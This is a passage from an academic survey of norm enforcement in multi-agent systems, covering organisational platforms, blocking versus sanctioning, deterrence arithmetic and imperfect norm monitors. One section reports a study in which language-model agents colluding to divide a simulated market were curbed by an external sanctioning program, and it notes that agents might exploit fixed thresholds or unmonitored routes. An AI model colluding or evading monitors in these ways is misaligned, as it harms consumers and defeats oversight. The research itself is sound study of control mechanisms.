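The running example also breaks the first condition. Hübner and colleagues place Lucio, a midfielder, in the defence, which has no midfielders. The OrgManager would have refused his request. He presumably belongs in the attack.

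Once the team begins a side attack, Lucio's role obliges him to commit to mission m2. The OrgManager accepts the commitment if the attack is not over, he has a role in a group responsible for it, and that role permits or requires the mission. It then notifies him when he can start each of his goals. He can take up his position in midfield once a back has the ball, but must wait for a pass before running to the back line. The players' programmers do not have to write any messages to coordinate this sequence.

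However, the OrgManager relies on the back to report that it has the ball. The stated condition for such a report is that the agent has committed to a mission containing the goal. If the back reports this falsely, the OrgManager will send Lucio forward too early. An agent can also leave a mission by declaring its unfinished goals impossible, and Hübner and colleagues mention no test of whether this is true.

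The OrgBox itself enforces one kind of rule by letting an agent send messages only to agents its role allows it to contact. Hübner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can bypass this restriction by using the communication network directly. AMELI prevents this by giving external agents access only to their governors.

S-Moise+ does not enforce authority. The description can give the coach authority over the players, but nothing makes a player obey. Hübner and colleagues think that enforcing it would probably require changing the agents' reasoning, which an external organisation cannot do. A designer could still express some orders as missions and have the organisation check whether the players commit to them.

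As evidence that the platform works, the paper mentions a football team that changed its organisation while it was running. The paper gives no figures for speed or for the number of agents the platform can handle.

### The obligation nobody enforces

S-Moise+ refuses forbidden requests, but if Lucio never commits to m2, there is no request to refuse. Dastani, Grossi and colleagues criticised this gap.

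The criticism was fair to the 2006 version. Hübner and colleagues themselves listed detecting violated obligations and a system of sanctions as future work. They were already close to detection, because the OrgManager has a procedure for finding all the missions an agent must take on. Comparing these with the missions the agent has taken on would show that Lucio has not committed to m2. But as in AMELI, the obligation has no deadline, so there is no way to tell whether Lucio is late or has just not committed yet.

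### Returning power to the agents

The next platform, ORA4MAS, replaced the single OrgManager. In *Organisational artifacts and agents for open multi-agent organisations*, Kitio, Boissier and colleagues (2007) build the organisation from agents and artefacts. They compare it to a human organisation, in which people work with the help of tools, and describe their aim as "giving the power back to the agents".

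Boissier and Hübner's 2009 framework divides the work between artefacts and organisational agents. Artefacts have no autonomy, so they suit rules with a definite answer. In the football team, an artefact for the defence can refuse a second goalkeeper, and another for the side attack can display which players have committed to which missions. An organisational agent, which acts on behalf of the organisation, can read this display and decide, for example, whether to fine Lucio or excuse him because he is covering for an injured player.

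This arrangement gives the organisation some discretion without letting anyone override the fixed limits. It also makes enforcement depend on the organisational agents. If none of them looks at the display, or if the responsible agent favours Lucio, the violation has no consequence.

Artefacts can also help agents to judge one another. *Instrumenting Multi-Agent Organisations with Artifacts to Support Reputation Processes* (Hübner, Vercouter and Boissier, 2009) proposes one that helps to build agents' reputations. It takes into account whether agents obey the norms, show initiative and contribute to the success of shared tasks, so an agent that obeys every norm but never helps the others would not get the best reputation.

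Agents still have to understand operations such as adopting a role or committing to a mission, which may have little to do with their ordinary work. To make this easier, *Embodied Organisations in MAS Environments* (2009) proposes "organisational embodiment rules", which form a programmable layer between the organisation and the artefacts that agents use in their work. For example, a rule could treat entering a meeting room as adopting the role of participant. Such a rule resembles a counts-as rule and connects the organisation to actions other than messages.

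### A normative language for Moise

The Moise group later answered the criticism about unfulfilled obligations with a small normative programming language, NPL. Designers still describe an organisation by its roles, groups and missions. Software translates this description into NPL, and an interpreter running on top of ORA4MAS applies the result. The interpreter therefore only has to handle norms and obligations, which are simpler than the full Moise description.

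An NPL norm has a condition and one of two consequences. The consequence `fail` blocks the change that would make the condition true. A norm with the condition "the defence has more than one goalkeeper" and this consequence keeps a second goalkeeper out. The other consequence creates an obligation with four parts:

obligation(*agent*, *reason*, *goal*, *deadline*)

The reason for Lucio's obligation is that he is a midfielder in a team that has started a side attack, and the goal is for him to commit to m2. If he does so before the deadline, the obligation is fulfilled. If the team calls off the attack first, the reason no longer holds and the obligation lapses. Otherwise the obligation becomes unfulfilled when the deadline passes, even if Lucio has done nothing that the interpreter could observe.

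Other norms can then refer to the unfulfilled obligation. One such norm might oblige the coach to replace Lucio within a minute, much as bob had to fine alice in Yan and colleagues' example. If the coach also fails to do this, the interpreter will detect it in the same way.

Detection is more reliable for some goals than for others. Lucio commits to a mission by sending a request that the organisation records, so he cannot falsely appear to have committed. But a player gets the ball on the pitch, where the organisation may still have to rely on the player's own report.

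## Blocking, sanctioning and obligations

NPL supports both blocking, through the consequence `fail`, and sanctioning, through norms that refer to unfulfilled obligations. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra et al., 2013) credits Jones and Sergot (1993) with first distinguishing the two for computer systems.

### What each response requires

Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (2007), show that sanctioning needs more rules than blocking. In their example, a norm forbids a national transplant organisation to use racial data when it allocates organs. A "check norm" obliges inspectors to carry out random checks every two months, and a "reaction norm" requires a fine if somebody has used the data. Like bob's duty to fine alice, these extra norms may themselves need enforcing. Grossi and colleagues summarise this in a formula:

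Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S))

S is the set of norms to implement, and Regiment(S) contains those whose violations the designer blocks. Enforce adds norms about checking for violations of the rest and reacting to them. If the designer blocks all violations, no norms remain to implement. Otherwise, somebody has to implement the resulting set of norms in turn. Human institutions go through several levels of this and stop at one where nobody punishes violations, such as a supreme court. Grossi and colleagues expect software institutions to need only one level, because the designer also programs the component that checks and fines. They note that this would change if an institution hired outside agents as enforcers.

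The two responses also differ in what they demand of the organisation:

| | Blocking | Sanctioning |
|---|---|---|
| When the organisation acts | Before the action takes effect | After the violation, possibly much later |
| What it has to find out | What the agent is attempting and whether the result is forbidden | That a violation has happened and who is responsible |
| What it has to control | Whether the action takes effect | Something the agent needs, such as money or access |
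| What it has to assume about the agent | Nothing | That the sanction makes the violation less attractive |
| What the agent can still choose | Any permitted action | Any action, at a price |

Sanctions are awkward for exogenous regulation because, as Grossi and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can design an effective one without assumptions about the agents' internals. A ban, for example, has no effect on an agent that doesn't mind being banned. Grossi and colleagues also think probation makes no sense for most software agents, because the agents will not treat it as a warning.

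Sanctions do not necessarily deter sophisticated agents better than simple ones. If a sanction stops a simple agent from reaching its only goal, the agent's developer has a reason to redesign it. An agent that sets its own goals can respond to the same sanction by switching to another goal. An agent that reasons about norms probably weighed the fine before breaking the rule, unless its programmer made it prefer compliance for its own sake.

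Sanctioning the agent's owner removes part of this difficulty. Noriega and colleagues point out that agents in commerce usually represent people, who bear the consequences of what their agents do. The organisation still needs a way to collect money from owners, but it only has to assume that they dislike losing it, which is a much safer assumption than one about unknown software.

### Whether an unbreakable rule is a norm

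According to Grossi and colleagues, it no longer makes sense to talk about norms if no violation can occur. To the agent, they write, a regimented norm "is just a fact". Noriega and colleagues compare such a constraint to a physical law like the conservation of energy. On this view, a marketplace that refuses every overdraft has no norm against overdrafts, because its accounts cannot fall below zero.

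This is right about the trader but not about the operator. The operator chose the rule, can repeal it, and may have to justify it to the traders. The rule also remains a standard for judging the software. If a fault lets an account fall below zero, the programmers will correct the software, whereas physicists who saw energy disappear would have to reconsider the law of conservation of energy. It seems more accurate to say that blocking removes the norm from the agent's decisions but not from the institution.

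The disagreement is mostly about words, but it has a practical side. Nobody can earn trust by playing legally in a chess program that accepts only legal moves, but Grossi and colleagues observe that a player who follows the rules may gain credit with the opponent when a referee might miss an illegal move. An organisation that blocks actions can recover some of this information about who follows the rules by recording refused attempts.

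### Reasons to tolerate violations

Dastani and colleagues object that blocking drastically reduces the agents' autonomy. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (2007), make the same complaint about the electronic institutions of their time. This objection is weak by itself, because a marketplace has no reason to protect a trader's freedom to spend money it doesn't have. Autonomy is valuable mainly when the agent has information that the rule's author lacked.

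Suppose the book marketplace forbids sellers to withdraw a listing after a buyer has accepted it, and a seller then discovers that the book is stolen. The seller should now withdraw the listing, but if the site blocks withdrawals, they cannot do so until the operator intervenes. If the site only fines sellers for withdrawing, the seller can withdraw the listing and ask the operator to waive the fine. Fines therefore let the organisation consider, after the event, circumstances that nobody listed beforehand.

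Norms can also conflict. The marketplace might have another rule that sellers must remove stolen goods from the site within an hour. Both rules are reasonable, but if the marketplace blocks withdrawals, sellers cannot follow the second. If both rules instead carry fines, the seller can break the one with the smaller fine. The violation then appears in the record, and the operator can use it to find and repair the conflict.

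Checking everything beforehand also takes time. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service that prevents damaged deliveries by making the carrier wait until the recipient has opened the parcel and approved its contents. Recipients would have to be at home, and every delivery would take longer. The passengers in Dastani and colleagues' station do not go through individual checks because these would cause queues.

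Grossi and colleagues add that violations can be useful to the violator. If a perfect referee sanctions illegal chess moves but does not prevent them, a player can make one to distract the opponent, who would probably not see this as an advantage of the system.

### Reasons to block

Blocking is better than sanctioning when nobody can undo the harm. If a trading program publishes its buyers' home addresses, a fine will not make the addresses private again. Grossi and colleagues distinguish sanctions that only deter from sanctions that also compensate the victims, but compensation works only when money can make up for the loss.

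Sanctions also fail against agents that have nothing to lose. A trader may have an empty account, or may be about to leave and return under another name. Grossi and colleagues suggest taking a deposit when an agent enters, which the institution can use to cover later fines and bills. The institution can be sure of collecting only as much as the deposit, but a large deposit keeps honest newcomers out. Sanctions can also come too late, because a faulty program can repeat a violation thousands of times before anybody imposes the first fine.

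Most institutions will therefore combine blocking and sanctioning. Grossi and colleagues expect them to block violations of a few norms and sanction violations of the others, and the transition rule of the Utrecht language supports both. Some violations cannot be blocked, however. Noriega and colleagues note that a bank's software can keep an account from being overdrawn, but cannot keep a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account contains.

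### Why blocking cannot make an agent act

Noriega and colleagues also say that nobody can prevent a seller from failing to ship goods that the buyer has paid for. As with Lucio's missing commitment, there is no action to refuse.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) makes this point precise for computer security. It considers monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a policy. An execution is a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and a property is a set of acceptable executions.

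A safety property means that nothing bad ever happens. If an execution σ violates it, there is a point after which no continuation can repair the damage:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ P

Here σ[..*i*] stands for the first *i* steps of σ.

A liveness property means that something good eventually happens. However an execution has begun, it can still turn out well:

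for every finite beginning τ, there is a continuation σ such that τσ ∈ P

"No account ever falls below zero" is a safety property. "Every buyer who has paid eventually receives the book" is a liveness property, because the seller can always send it later.

Schneider proves that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The proof has three parts:

1. The monitor observes a single execution, so the policy has to judge each execution separately. This already excludes bans on information flow. Whether a published value reveals a secret depends on what the program would have published if the secret had been different.
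2. The monitor cannot see the future, and the program might stop at any moment. The monitor therefore cannot allow an unacceptable beginning in the hope of an acceptable end.
3. If the monitor rejects an execution, it has to do so after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, but such a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody should have to wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The rule is violated as soon as the time is up, and the monitor cannot prevent this because it cannot stop time. If the limit is a number of program steps, the monitor can enforce it, because halting the program also stops the count. Basin et al. (2012) refine this analysis by separating the actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

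### A duty to deliver

One of Schneider's examples closely resembles the book marketplace. After a customer pays for a service, the monitor rejects every step by the provider except serving that customer. The provider can still stop working altogether and keep the money without breaking the policy.

The marketplace operator could write a seller's duty to deliver in several ways:

| Rule for a seller whose buyer has paid | Kind of property | Can a monitor enforce it by halting the seller? | Can the organisation sanction violations? |
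|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing else on the site until the book is on its way | Safety | Yes, but the seller can remain idle | Yes |
| Send the book at some point | Liveness | No | No, because it is never too late to comply |
| Send the book within five days | Safety | No, because the clock keeps running | Yes, once the five days are over |

An organisation can neither block nor sanction violations of the second rule. It can sanction an agent only once a violation is certain, and a violation of a duty without a deadline is never certain. This is why the obligations in AMELI and S-Moise+ could stay pending forever. Adding a deadline turns the duty into a safety property. The organisation can then detect a violation, although it still cannot prevent one by halting the seller.

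### Inserting and suppressing actions

Some monitors can do more than halt an agent. An edit automaton, for example, reads an agent's actions one at a time and can let each one through, suppress it, or insert actions the agent did not attempt. It can therefore enforce some properties that are not safety properties.

One of these is "every payment is followed by a delivery". If a monitor that can only halt agents lets a buyer pay, the seller may never deliver. Refusing all payments would satisfy the rule, but nobody could buy anything. Schneider warns that enforcing a stricter policy than necessary can have such effects.

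An edit automaton can hold the payment back until the seller delivers:

| Attempted action | What takes effect | What the monitor is holding |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer pays 20 euros | Nothing yet | The payment |
| The seller lists another book | The new listing | The payment |
| The seller sends the book | The payment, then the delivery | Nothing |

If the seller never sends the book, the payment never takes effect, so the rule holds. An escrow service, which keeps a buyer's money until the goods arrive, works in much the same way.

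In a real marketplace, the monitor would also have to insert a notice that the money is there, because the seller will not send a book without knowing this. It would also need a timer, so that the buyer gets the money back if nothing happens.

Even then, the buyer ends up with a refund and no book, because the monitor satisfied the rule by cancelling the payment. It can bring about a delivery only if the organisation is able to carry it out. For example, the monitor can insert the transfer of an e-book to the buyer if the marketplace stores the file, but it has no action it can insert to deliver a printed book from the seller's house.

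The controllers of law-governed interaction could return a client's unused budget because the budget existed only in their own records. Grossi and colleagues also count acting on an agent's behalf as a type of sanction, for example paying its bill from its deposit. An organisation can therefore often fulfil an agent's duty to pay by making the payment itself, if it holds the money. Other duties depend on the agent's own decision, and the organisation can only try to influence that decision.

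### When a fine deters

Suppose that breaking a rule gains an agent *g*, that the organisation detects the violation with probability *p*, and that the fine is *F*. An agent that cares only about its average result gets *g* − *pF* from breaking the rule and 0 from complying. It does better by complying when

*pF* > *g*

Take a railway with a fine of 50 credits, and assume that a ticket costs 8. Travelling without a ticket saves 8 credits and costs 50*p* on average. These are equal when *p* = 8/50 = 0.16, so inspectors have to catch more than 16 of every 100 rides without a ticket:

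| Probability of detection | Average fine per ride | Average result of not buying a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.50 | gain of 5.50 |
| 0.10 | 5.00 | gain of 3.00 |
| 0.16 | 8.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 12.50 | loss of 4.50 |

If the inspectors catch only one ticketless ride in ten, the railway can raise the fine above 80 credits instead of hiring more inspectors. This costs less, but it works only on passengers who can pay. A passenger with 20 credits cannot lose more than 20, so deterring them requires a detection rate above 0.4, however high the official fine is. Fining innocent passengers also weakens deterrence, because buying a ticket no longer guarantees avoiding a fine. If a passenger with a ticket is fined with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > *g*. With *q* = 0.05 and a fine of 50 credits, the inspectors have to catch more than 21 in 100 ticketless rides.

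Detection is certain in the Utrecht railway, so any fine above 8 credits would be enough to deter fare-dodging on a single ride. But unpaid fines do not add up there, so a passenger who never buys a ticket owes only the 60 credits from the first ride, and from the eighth ride on is better off than a passenger who always buys one.

Fagundes and colleagues built agents that compare the expected utility of obeying a norm with that of breaking it. Yan and colleagues describe the work as using Markov decision processes, which model step-by-step choices whose results depend partly on chance. The enforcement mechanism observes the system and the agents imperfectly, and it penalises an agent only if it detects the violation. Poor observation therefore makes violations more attractive, even if the fine stays the same.

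Good observation also costs money, so full deterrence may not be worth it. Suppose one inspection costs the railway 2 credits. Inspecting 16 in 100 rides then costs an average of 0.32 credits per ride, including the rides of honest passengers. If only one passenger in 50 would travel without a ticket when there are no inspections, not inspecting loses the railway 8/50 = 0.16 credits per ride. The railway would then be better off tolerating the violations, at least until more passengers notice the lack of inspections and stop buying tickets.

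This assumes that agents weigh gains against expected losses. N-2APL agents, for example, follow their fixed ranking instead, however likely a fine is. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether fines work on a given type of agent.

### Fines and written instructions in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested external sanctions on agents built on language models. In their simulation, two firms sell two products, and a language model runs each firm. In every round the firms choose how much of each product to make, without being able to communicate. The price of a product falls as the total quantity *Q* rises:

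*P* = α − *Q*/β

Economists call this a Cournot market. The setup follows an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), with α = 100, β = 2 and a limit of 100 units per firm per round. Each firm can make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product differs between firms.

The benchmark is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can earn more by changing only its own quantities. With these values, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheap product and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 per round. If the firms instead divide the market, so that each makes 60 units of its cheap product and none of the other, each earns 1,800. Buyers are worse off, because the price rises from about 63 to 70. Lin and colleagues had found that language models moved towards such a division without being told to collude.

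Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions:

- In the ungoverned condition, the firms' only instruction was to maximise long-run profit.
- In the constitutional condition, the prompt also contained a fixed text that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output. It mentioned possible monitoring but no specific penalty.
- In the institutional condition, an external program examined the public market results and imposed sanctions.

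The external program applies fixed thresholds to the firms' quantities and market shares, without using a language model, and moves a firm from "active" to "warning", "fined" and then "suspended". Fines take 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200. Each firm sees its status in every round and can return to good standing by changing its behaviour. Suspension blocks a firm by setting its production to zero for a time, while the other measures leave firms free to choose their quantities.

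A public file lists all the states and transitions, and the program is limited to those. The companion paper *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* (2026) argues that regulators could inspect such a file without access to anybody's agents.

The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against itself and each of the others, giving six combinations. Each condition had 15 runs per combination, for a total of 90.

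Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run by measuring how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's market was, compared with the equilibrium. They measured concentration as the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 if two firms sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. They then assigned each run a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

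| | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Excess specialisation (higher of the two firms) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Mean total profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The institution lowered the mean tier in all six combinations. The written prohibition lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

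The threat of sanctions did not completely deter the firms. Over the 90 institutional runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Only nine runs had no sanctions or other measures.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give the same condition for deterrence as above, that the expected sanction must be at least as large as the gain from collusion. In this market, a firm gains about 356 per round from dividing the products. The lowest fine would take 630 of a profit of 1,800, so it deters if the firm expects it in more than 56 per cent of rounds. The thresholds for the two higher fines are 26 and 20 per cent. However, their condition compares the gain from one round with the expected sanction over a whole monitoring period. If that period covers several rounds, the expected sanction has to exceed the gain from all of them.

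The experiment shows that the institution as a whole changed the firms' behaviour, but not that the fines did. The notices also advised firms to diversify and avoid market division, and reported how many clean rounds each firm still needed, while firms in the constitutional condition got the same general text every time. A fourth condition, with the same notices but no fines, would separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. The researchers had also tried several versions of the institution before choosing one, and compared it with a single constitution. However, they collected the reported results in new runs after making that choice.

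Another problem is that the tiers measure specialisation and concentration, the same two things the program penalised. If both firms had cut their output of each product by the same proportion, prices would have risen, but the run would have counted as tier 0. The program also checked whether firms changed their quantities together, but the tiers do not include this.

Firms can also specialise without colluding. If both accepted the market price, as in perfect competition, each could produce 100 units of the product it makes more cheaply and sell them at 50. Buyers would get more goods at a lower price than in the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, but the run would still count as severe collusion.

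The profits do not show whether the firms benefited from dividing the market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report an "excess" profit of 26.63 for the ungoverned firms, but this number matches the profit of an entire run divided by the equilibrium profit of one round, minus one. In equilibrium, the two firms together would earn about 2,889 per round, so the ungoverned firms' total of 79,829 is less than they would earn in 28 rounds. If the run lasted 28 rounds or more, even the ungoverned firms earned less than they would have in equilibrium. Lin and colleagues used runs of 50 rounds and noted that their firms often produced more than a monopolist would.

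Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that a two-firm market leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors. They also expect that agents could learn to exploit fixed thresholds, for example by staying just below them. They propose testing the institution with more firms and with direct communication between firms.

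## What an outside observer can detect

A fine deters an agent only if the organisation is likely enough to detect the violation, which depends on what the organisation can observe. In the simulated market of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the external program could read every firm's output in every round, but few organisations have that much information.

The part of an organisation that makes the observations is its monitor. Formally, a monitor is a function *m* that gives an observation *m*(*t*) for each trace *t*, such as a list of sensor readings. A norm divides the possible traces into compliant and violating ones. The organisation can detect all violations without ever accusing a compliant agent only if

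*m*(*t*) ≠ *m*(*t*′) for every compliant trace *t* and every violating trace *t*′

A norm that meets this condition is fully monitorable. No monitor can make a norm about hidden intentions fully monitorable, because compliance and violation can produce identical traces. More often, a norm is not fully monitorable because the traces differ but the monitor's observations of them are the same.

Take a station with two gates and a norm that nobody may enter without a ticket. The north gate reports each passenger and whether they have a ticket, while the south gate reports nothing:

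| What passenger *i* does | Observation | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Enters by the north gate with a ticket | *i*, ticket | Kept |
| Enters by the north gate without a ticket | *i*, no ticket | Violated |
| Enters by the south gate with a ticket | Nothing | Kept |
| Enters by the south gate without a ticket | Nothing | Violated |

The last two rows have the same observation, so the norm is not fully monitorable. The operator could fix this by installing a sensor at the south gate or limiting the norm to the north gate. A lock that opens the south gate only for ticket holders would also make the norm fully monitorable, even though it reports nothing, because it makes the trace in the last row impossible.

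An average detection rate is a poor guide to deterrence when agents can choose where to break the rule. If passengers without tickets happen to split evenly between the gates, the organisation detects half of the violations, far more than the 16 per cent needed for the railway's fine of 50 credits to deter them. But a passenger who knows that the south gate is silent can use it without risk of detection, so no fine will deter them.

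### Kinds of monitor and how to combine them

Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a monitor by the possibilities that remain after an observation. They call an infinite sequence of states a run and write *R* for the set of all possible runs. A monitor is then a function

*m* : *R* → P(*R*)

where P(*R*) is the set of all subsets of *R*. If *r* is the run that actually occurs, *m*(*r*) contains every run that might have occurred, judging by the monitor's output. They define four properties:

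- A monitor is correct if *m*(*r*) always contains *r*, so it never rules out what really happened. A noisy camera may fail this test.
- It is ideal if *m*(*r*) = {*r*}, so it always identifies the exact run.
- It is broken if *m*(*r*) is empty for some run.
- It is consistent if any two runs in the same set *m*(*r*) are also indistinguishable from each other.

The monitor detects a violation if every run in *m*(*r*) violates the norm, and compliance if every run in *m*(*r*) complies. If some runs in the set violate the norm and others comply, the result is "indifference", as it is for everyone who uses the south gate.

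A monitor is sound for a norm if every violation it reports is real, complete if it reports every real violation, and sufficient if it is both. Correct monitors are always sound. The actual run is one of the possibilities, so if all the possibilities are violations, the actual run is one too. A correct monitor can therefore miss violations but cannot accuse anyone wrongly. (The terms for these errors vary. Bulling and colleagues call a false accusation a "false negative", but most authors use that term for a missed violation.)

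The simplest monitors in the framework check whether a run has a single property, which the designer writes in temporal logic. Such a monitor is always correct. But unless the norm is one that agents always keep or always break, the monitor is sufficient only if checking the property amounts to checking whether the agents kept the norm.

Combining monitors is more useful. If two monitors observe the same run, only the possibilities that both leave open remain:

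(*m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂)(*r*) = *m*₁(*r*) ∩ *m*₂(*r*)

With *n* yes-or-no monitors, the organisation can distinguish up to 2ⁿ classes of runs.

In the main example, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. Each can wait or drive forward. The norm is that the car from the right goes first if both are waiting, and that the two are never on the narrow stretch together. One possible monitor checks whether the left car gets through before the right one. If so, the left car must have broken the norm, but the monitor misses the violation in which both cars enter and leave together.

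Bulling and colleagues then combine three monitors. Each checks whether one particular description of the right car is true whenever the left car enters:

| When the left car enters, the right car | "It is waiting" | "It stays on the narrow stretch" | "It enters too" | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is waiting | Yes | No | No | Violated |
| Stays on the narrow stretch | No | Yes | No | Violated |
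| Enters too | No | No | Yes | Violated |
| Is leaving or has left | No | No | No | Kept |
| (The left car never enters) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |

In the last row, all three answers are "yes" because no entry could make the description false. The three monitors are sufficient together, since each row has a different combination of answers. None could detect any violation alone, because each column has both "yes" and "no" in rows where the cars kept the norm. An operator who tested the monitors one at a time might wrongly discard all three.

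If designers may ask any question, it is easy to show that a sufficient monitor exists, because they can ask about the norm itself. Checking whether a particular monitor is sufficient is harder. Bulling and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. All known algorithms for such problems can take exponential time. The same result holds for checking a single monitor, checking a given combination, and finding out whether any selection from a set of monitors is sufficient. Designers can run the check before the system starts, and its complexity is no higher than that of ordinary model checking in the same logic.

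To find out whether any selection of monitors is sufficient, a designer needs to test only the full set. Adding another correct monitor can only remove possibilities, so if any selection is sufficient, the full set is too. A designer will usually want the cheapest sufficient selection, but Bulling and colleagues leave costs to future work. Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi take up this problem in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, for monitors that each have a cost and can observe only part of the system. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a monitor that selects which resources to deploy.

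### Replacing a norm with one that the monitor can check

If better monitors are too expensive, the organisation can change the norm instead. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) shows how to find the closest norm that a given monitor can check perfectly.

Alechina and colleagues describe a monitor that can answer a fixed, finite set Φ of yes-or-no queries about each state. Two states look the same to the monitor if all the answers are the same, and two traces look the same if their states do at every step. The traces are finite, which suits a running system better than the infinite runs used by Bulling and colleagues.

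One example is a road with a limit of 60 miles an hour between positions 1 and 3, where cars drive at 60, 70 or 80. The monitor can identify a car's position, but its speed camera can only distinguish 80 from the two lower speeds, so it cannot detect that a car driving at 70 in that stretch is breaking the limit.

The replacement norm must never count a compliant driver as a violator. Among the norms that meet this requirement and use only the available queries, the best one catches every violation that any of the others would catch. To construct it, Alechina and colleagues approximate each condition φ in the norm in two ways:

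- The inner approximation φ⁻ is true only when the monitor's answers guarantee φ.
- The outer approximation φ⁺ is true whenever the answers are compatible with φ.

With *c* for a norm's condition, φ for the situation it requires or forbids and *d* for its deadline, the replacements are:

| | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | (*c*, O(φ), *d*) | (*c*⁻, O(φ⁺), *d*⁻) |
| Prohibition | (*c*, P(φ), *d*) | (*c*⁻, P(φ⁻), *d*⁺) |

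The agent gets the benefit of the doubt. Obligations and prohibitions begin only when their conditions certainly hold. An obligation counts as fulfilled if the agent may have fulfilled it, and becomes overdue only when its deadline has certainly passed. A prohibition applies only to situations that are certainly forbidden, and ends as soon as its deadline may have arrived.

On the road, the positions are observable, so only the speed needs approximating:

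| Speed | Camera's answer to "60 or 70?" | Original limit | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| 70 | Yes | Violated | Kept |
| 80 | No | Violated | Violated |

The replacement is effectively a limit of 70. A stricter replacement that caught everyone driving at 70 would have to forbid all three speeds, because no camera reading guarantees that a car is driving at 60.

On a long motorway, the operator can also choose between a few accurate cameras, which enforce the exact limit but only nearby, and many cheap ones, which cover more of the road but enforce a higher limit. In another example, a university requires lecturers to return proper feedback by a deadline. Software can hardly judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check for a grade and a minimum amount of text.

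Alechina and colleagues want agents to know the replacement norm, because an agent that reasons about norms needs to know which ones are in force. But publishing it may change behaviour. Drivers who kept to 60 because they were unsure about the camera would learn that 70 is safe. The replacement is optimal for detecting violations of the original norm in a given set of traces, but it won't necessarily lead to the fewest violations.

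Alechina and colleagues require a replacement norm to work in every system that fits the stated background facts. This rules out norms that improve detection by relying on coincidences. Suppose that, at present, every car that reaches the restricted road has passed a toll gate. A norm that starts at the toll gate would work as well as one that starts at position 1, but only until somebody opens another entrance.

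Constructing the replacement can take exponential time, since the method goes through the possible combinations of facts and queries. The problem is provably at least as hard as finding an interpolant, which is a formula that connects two others using only the vocabulary they share. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, some interpolants are exponentially long, so every method takes exponential time in the worst case. This hardly matters for a norm with a handful of conditions, and designers need to construct the replacement only once. Checking the norm at run time takes a single pass through the trace and one bit of memory to record whether the norm is active.

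### Reconstructing actions that nobody observed

Sometimes the operator can change neither the norms nor the sensors. A marketplace, for example, cannot rewrite trading law to suit its software. For such cases, *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* by Criado and Such proposes that the monitor infer unobserved actions from observed ones.

They use three robots that move between six offices, and a norm that no robot may move into an office that is occupied. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. At the start, robot *r*1 is in office *a*, *r*2 in *d* and *r*3 in *e*. The robots then make two moves each:

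| Robot | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|
| *r*1 | *a* to *b*, observed | *b* to *c*, observed |
| *r*2 | *d* to *a*, not observed | *a* to *e*, not observed |
| *r*3 | *e* to *a*, not observed | *a* to *b*, observed |

A monitor that considers only observed actions detects no violation in the first move. But *r*3 starts its second move from *a*, so it must already have moved from *e* to *a*. When it did so, *r*1 was in *a*, so *r*3 violated the norm. A monitor that also infers unobserved actions can detect this violation, even though no camera recorded it.

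*r*2 could take a corridor from *d* only to *a* or *e*, and both were occupied. The monitor cannot tell which way *r*2 went, but either move was a violation. Criado and Such call this a discovered violation, as opposed to an identified one.

They give two algorithms. Full reconstruction works in three steps:

1. It finds every combination of actions by the unobserved agents that fits the observed actions and the known facts before and after.
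2. It keeps only the actions that occur in every combination.
3. It adds these actions to the record, along with the facts that must have been true before and after them.

The number of combinations grows exponentially. In approximate reconstruction, the monitor therefore considers each unobserved agent separately and lists the actions that agent could have performed. If only one action is possible, the agent must have performed it, and the monitor uses this to shorten the other agents' lists. If several actions remain and all are forbidden, the monitor has found a violation. The time this takes grows with the square of the number of agents.

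Both algorithms need information from the following step, so they can help with sanctioning but not with blocking. By the time the monitor infers that *r*3 entered an occupied office, *r*3 has already left.

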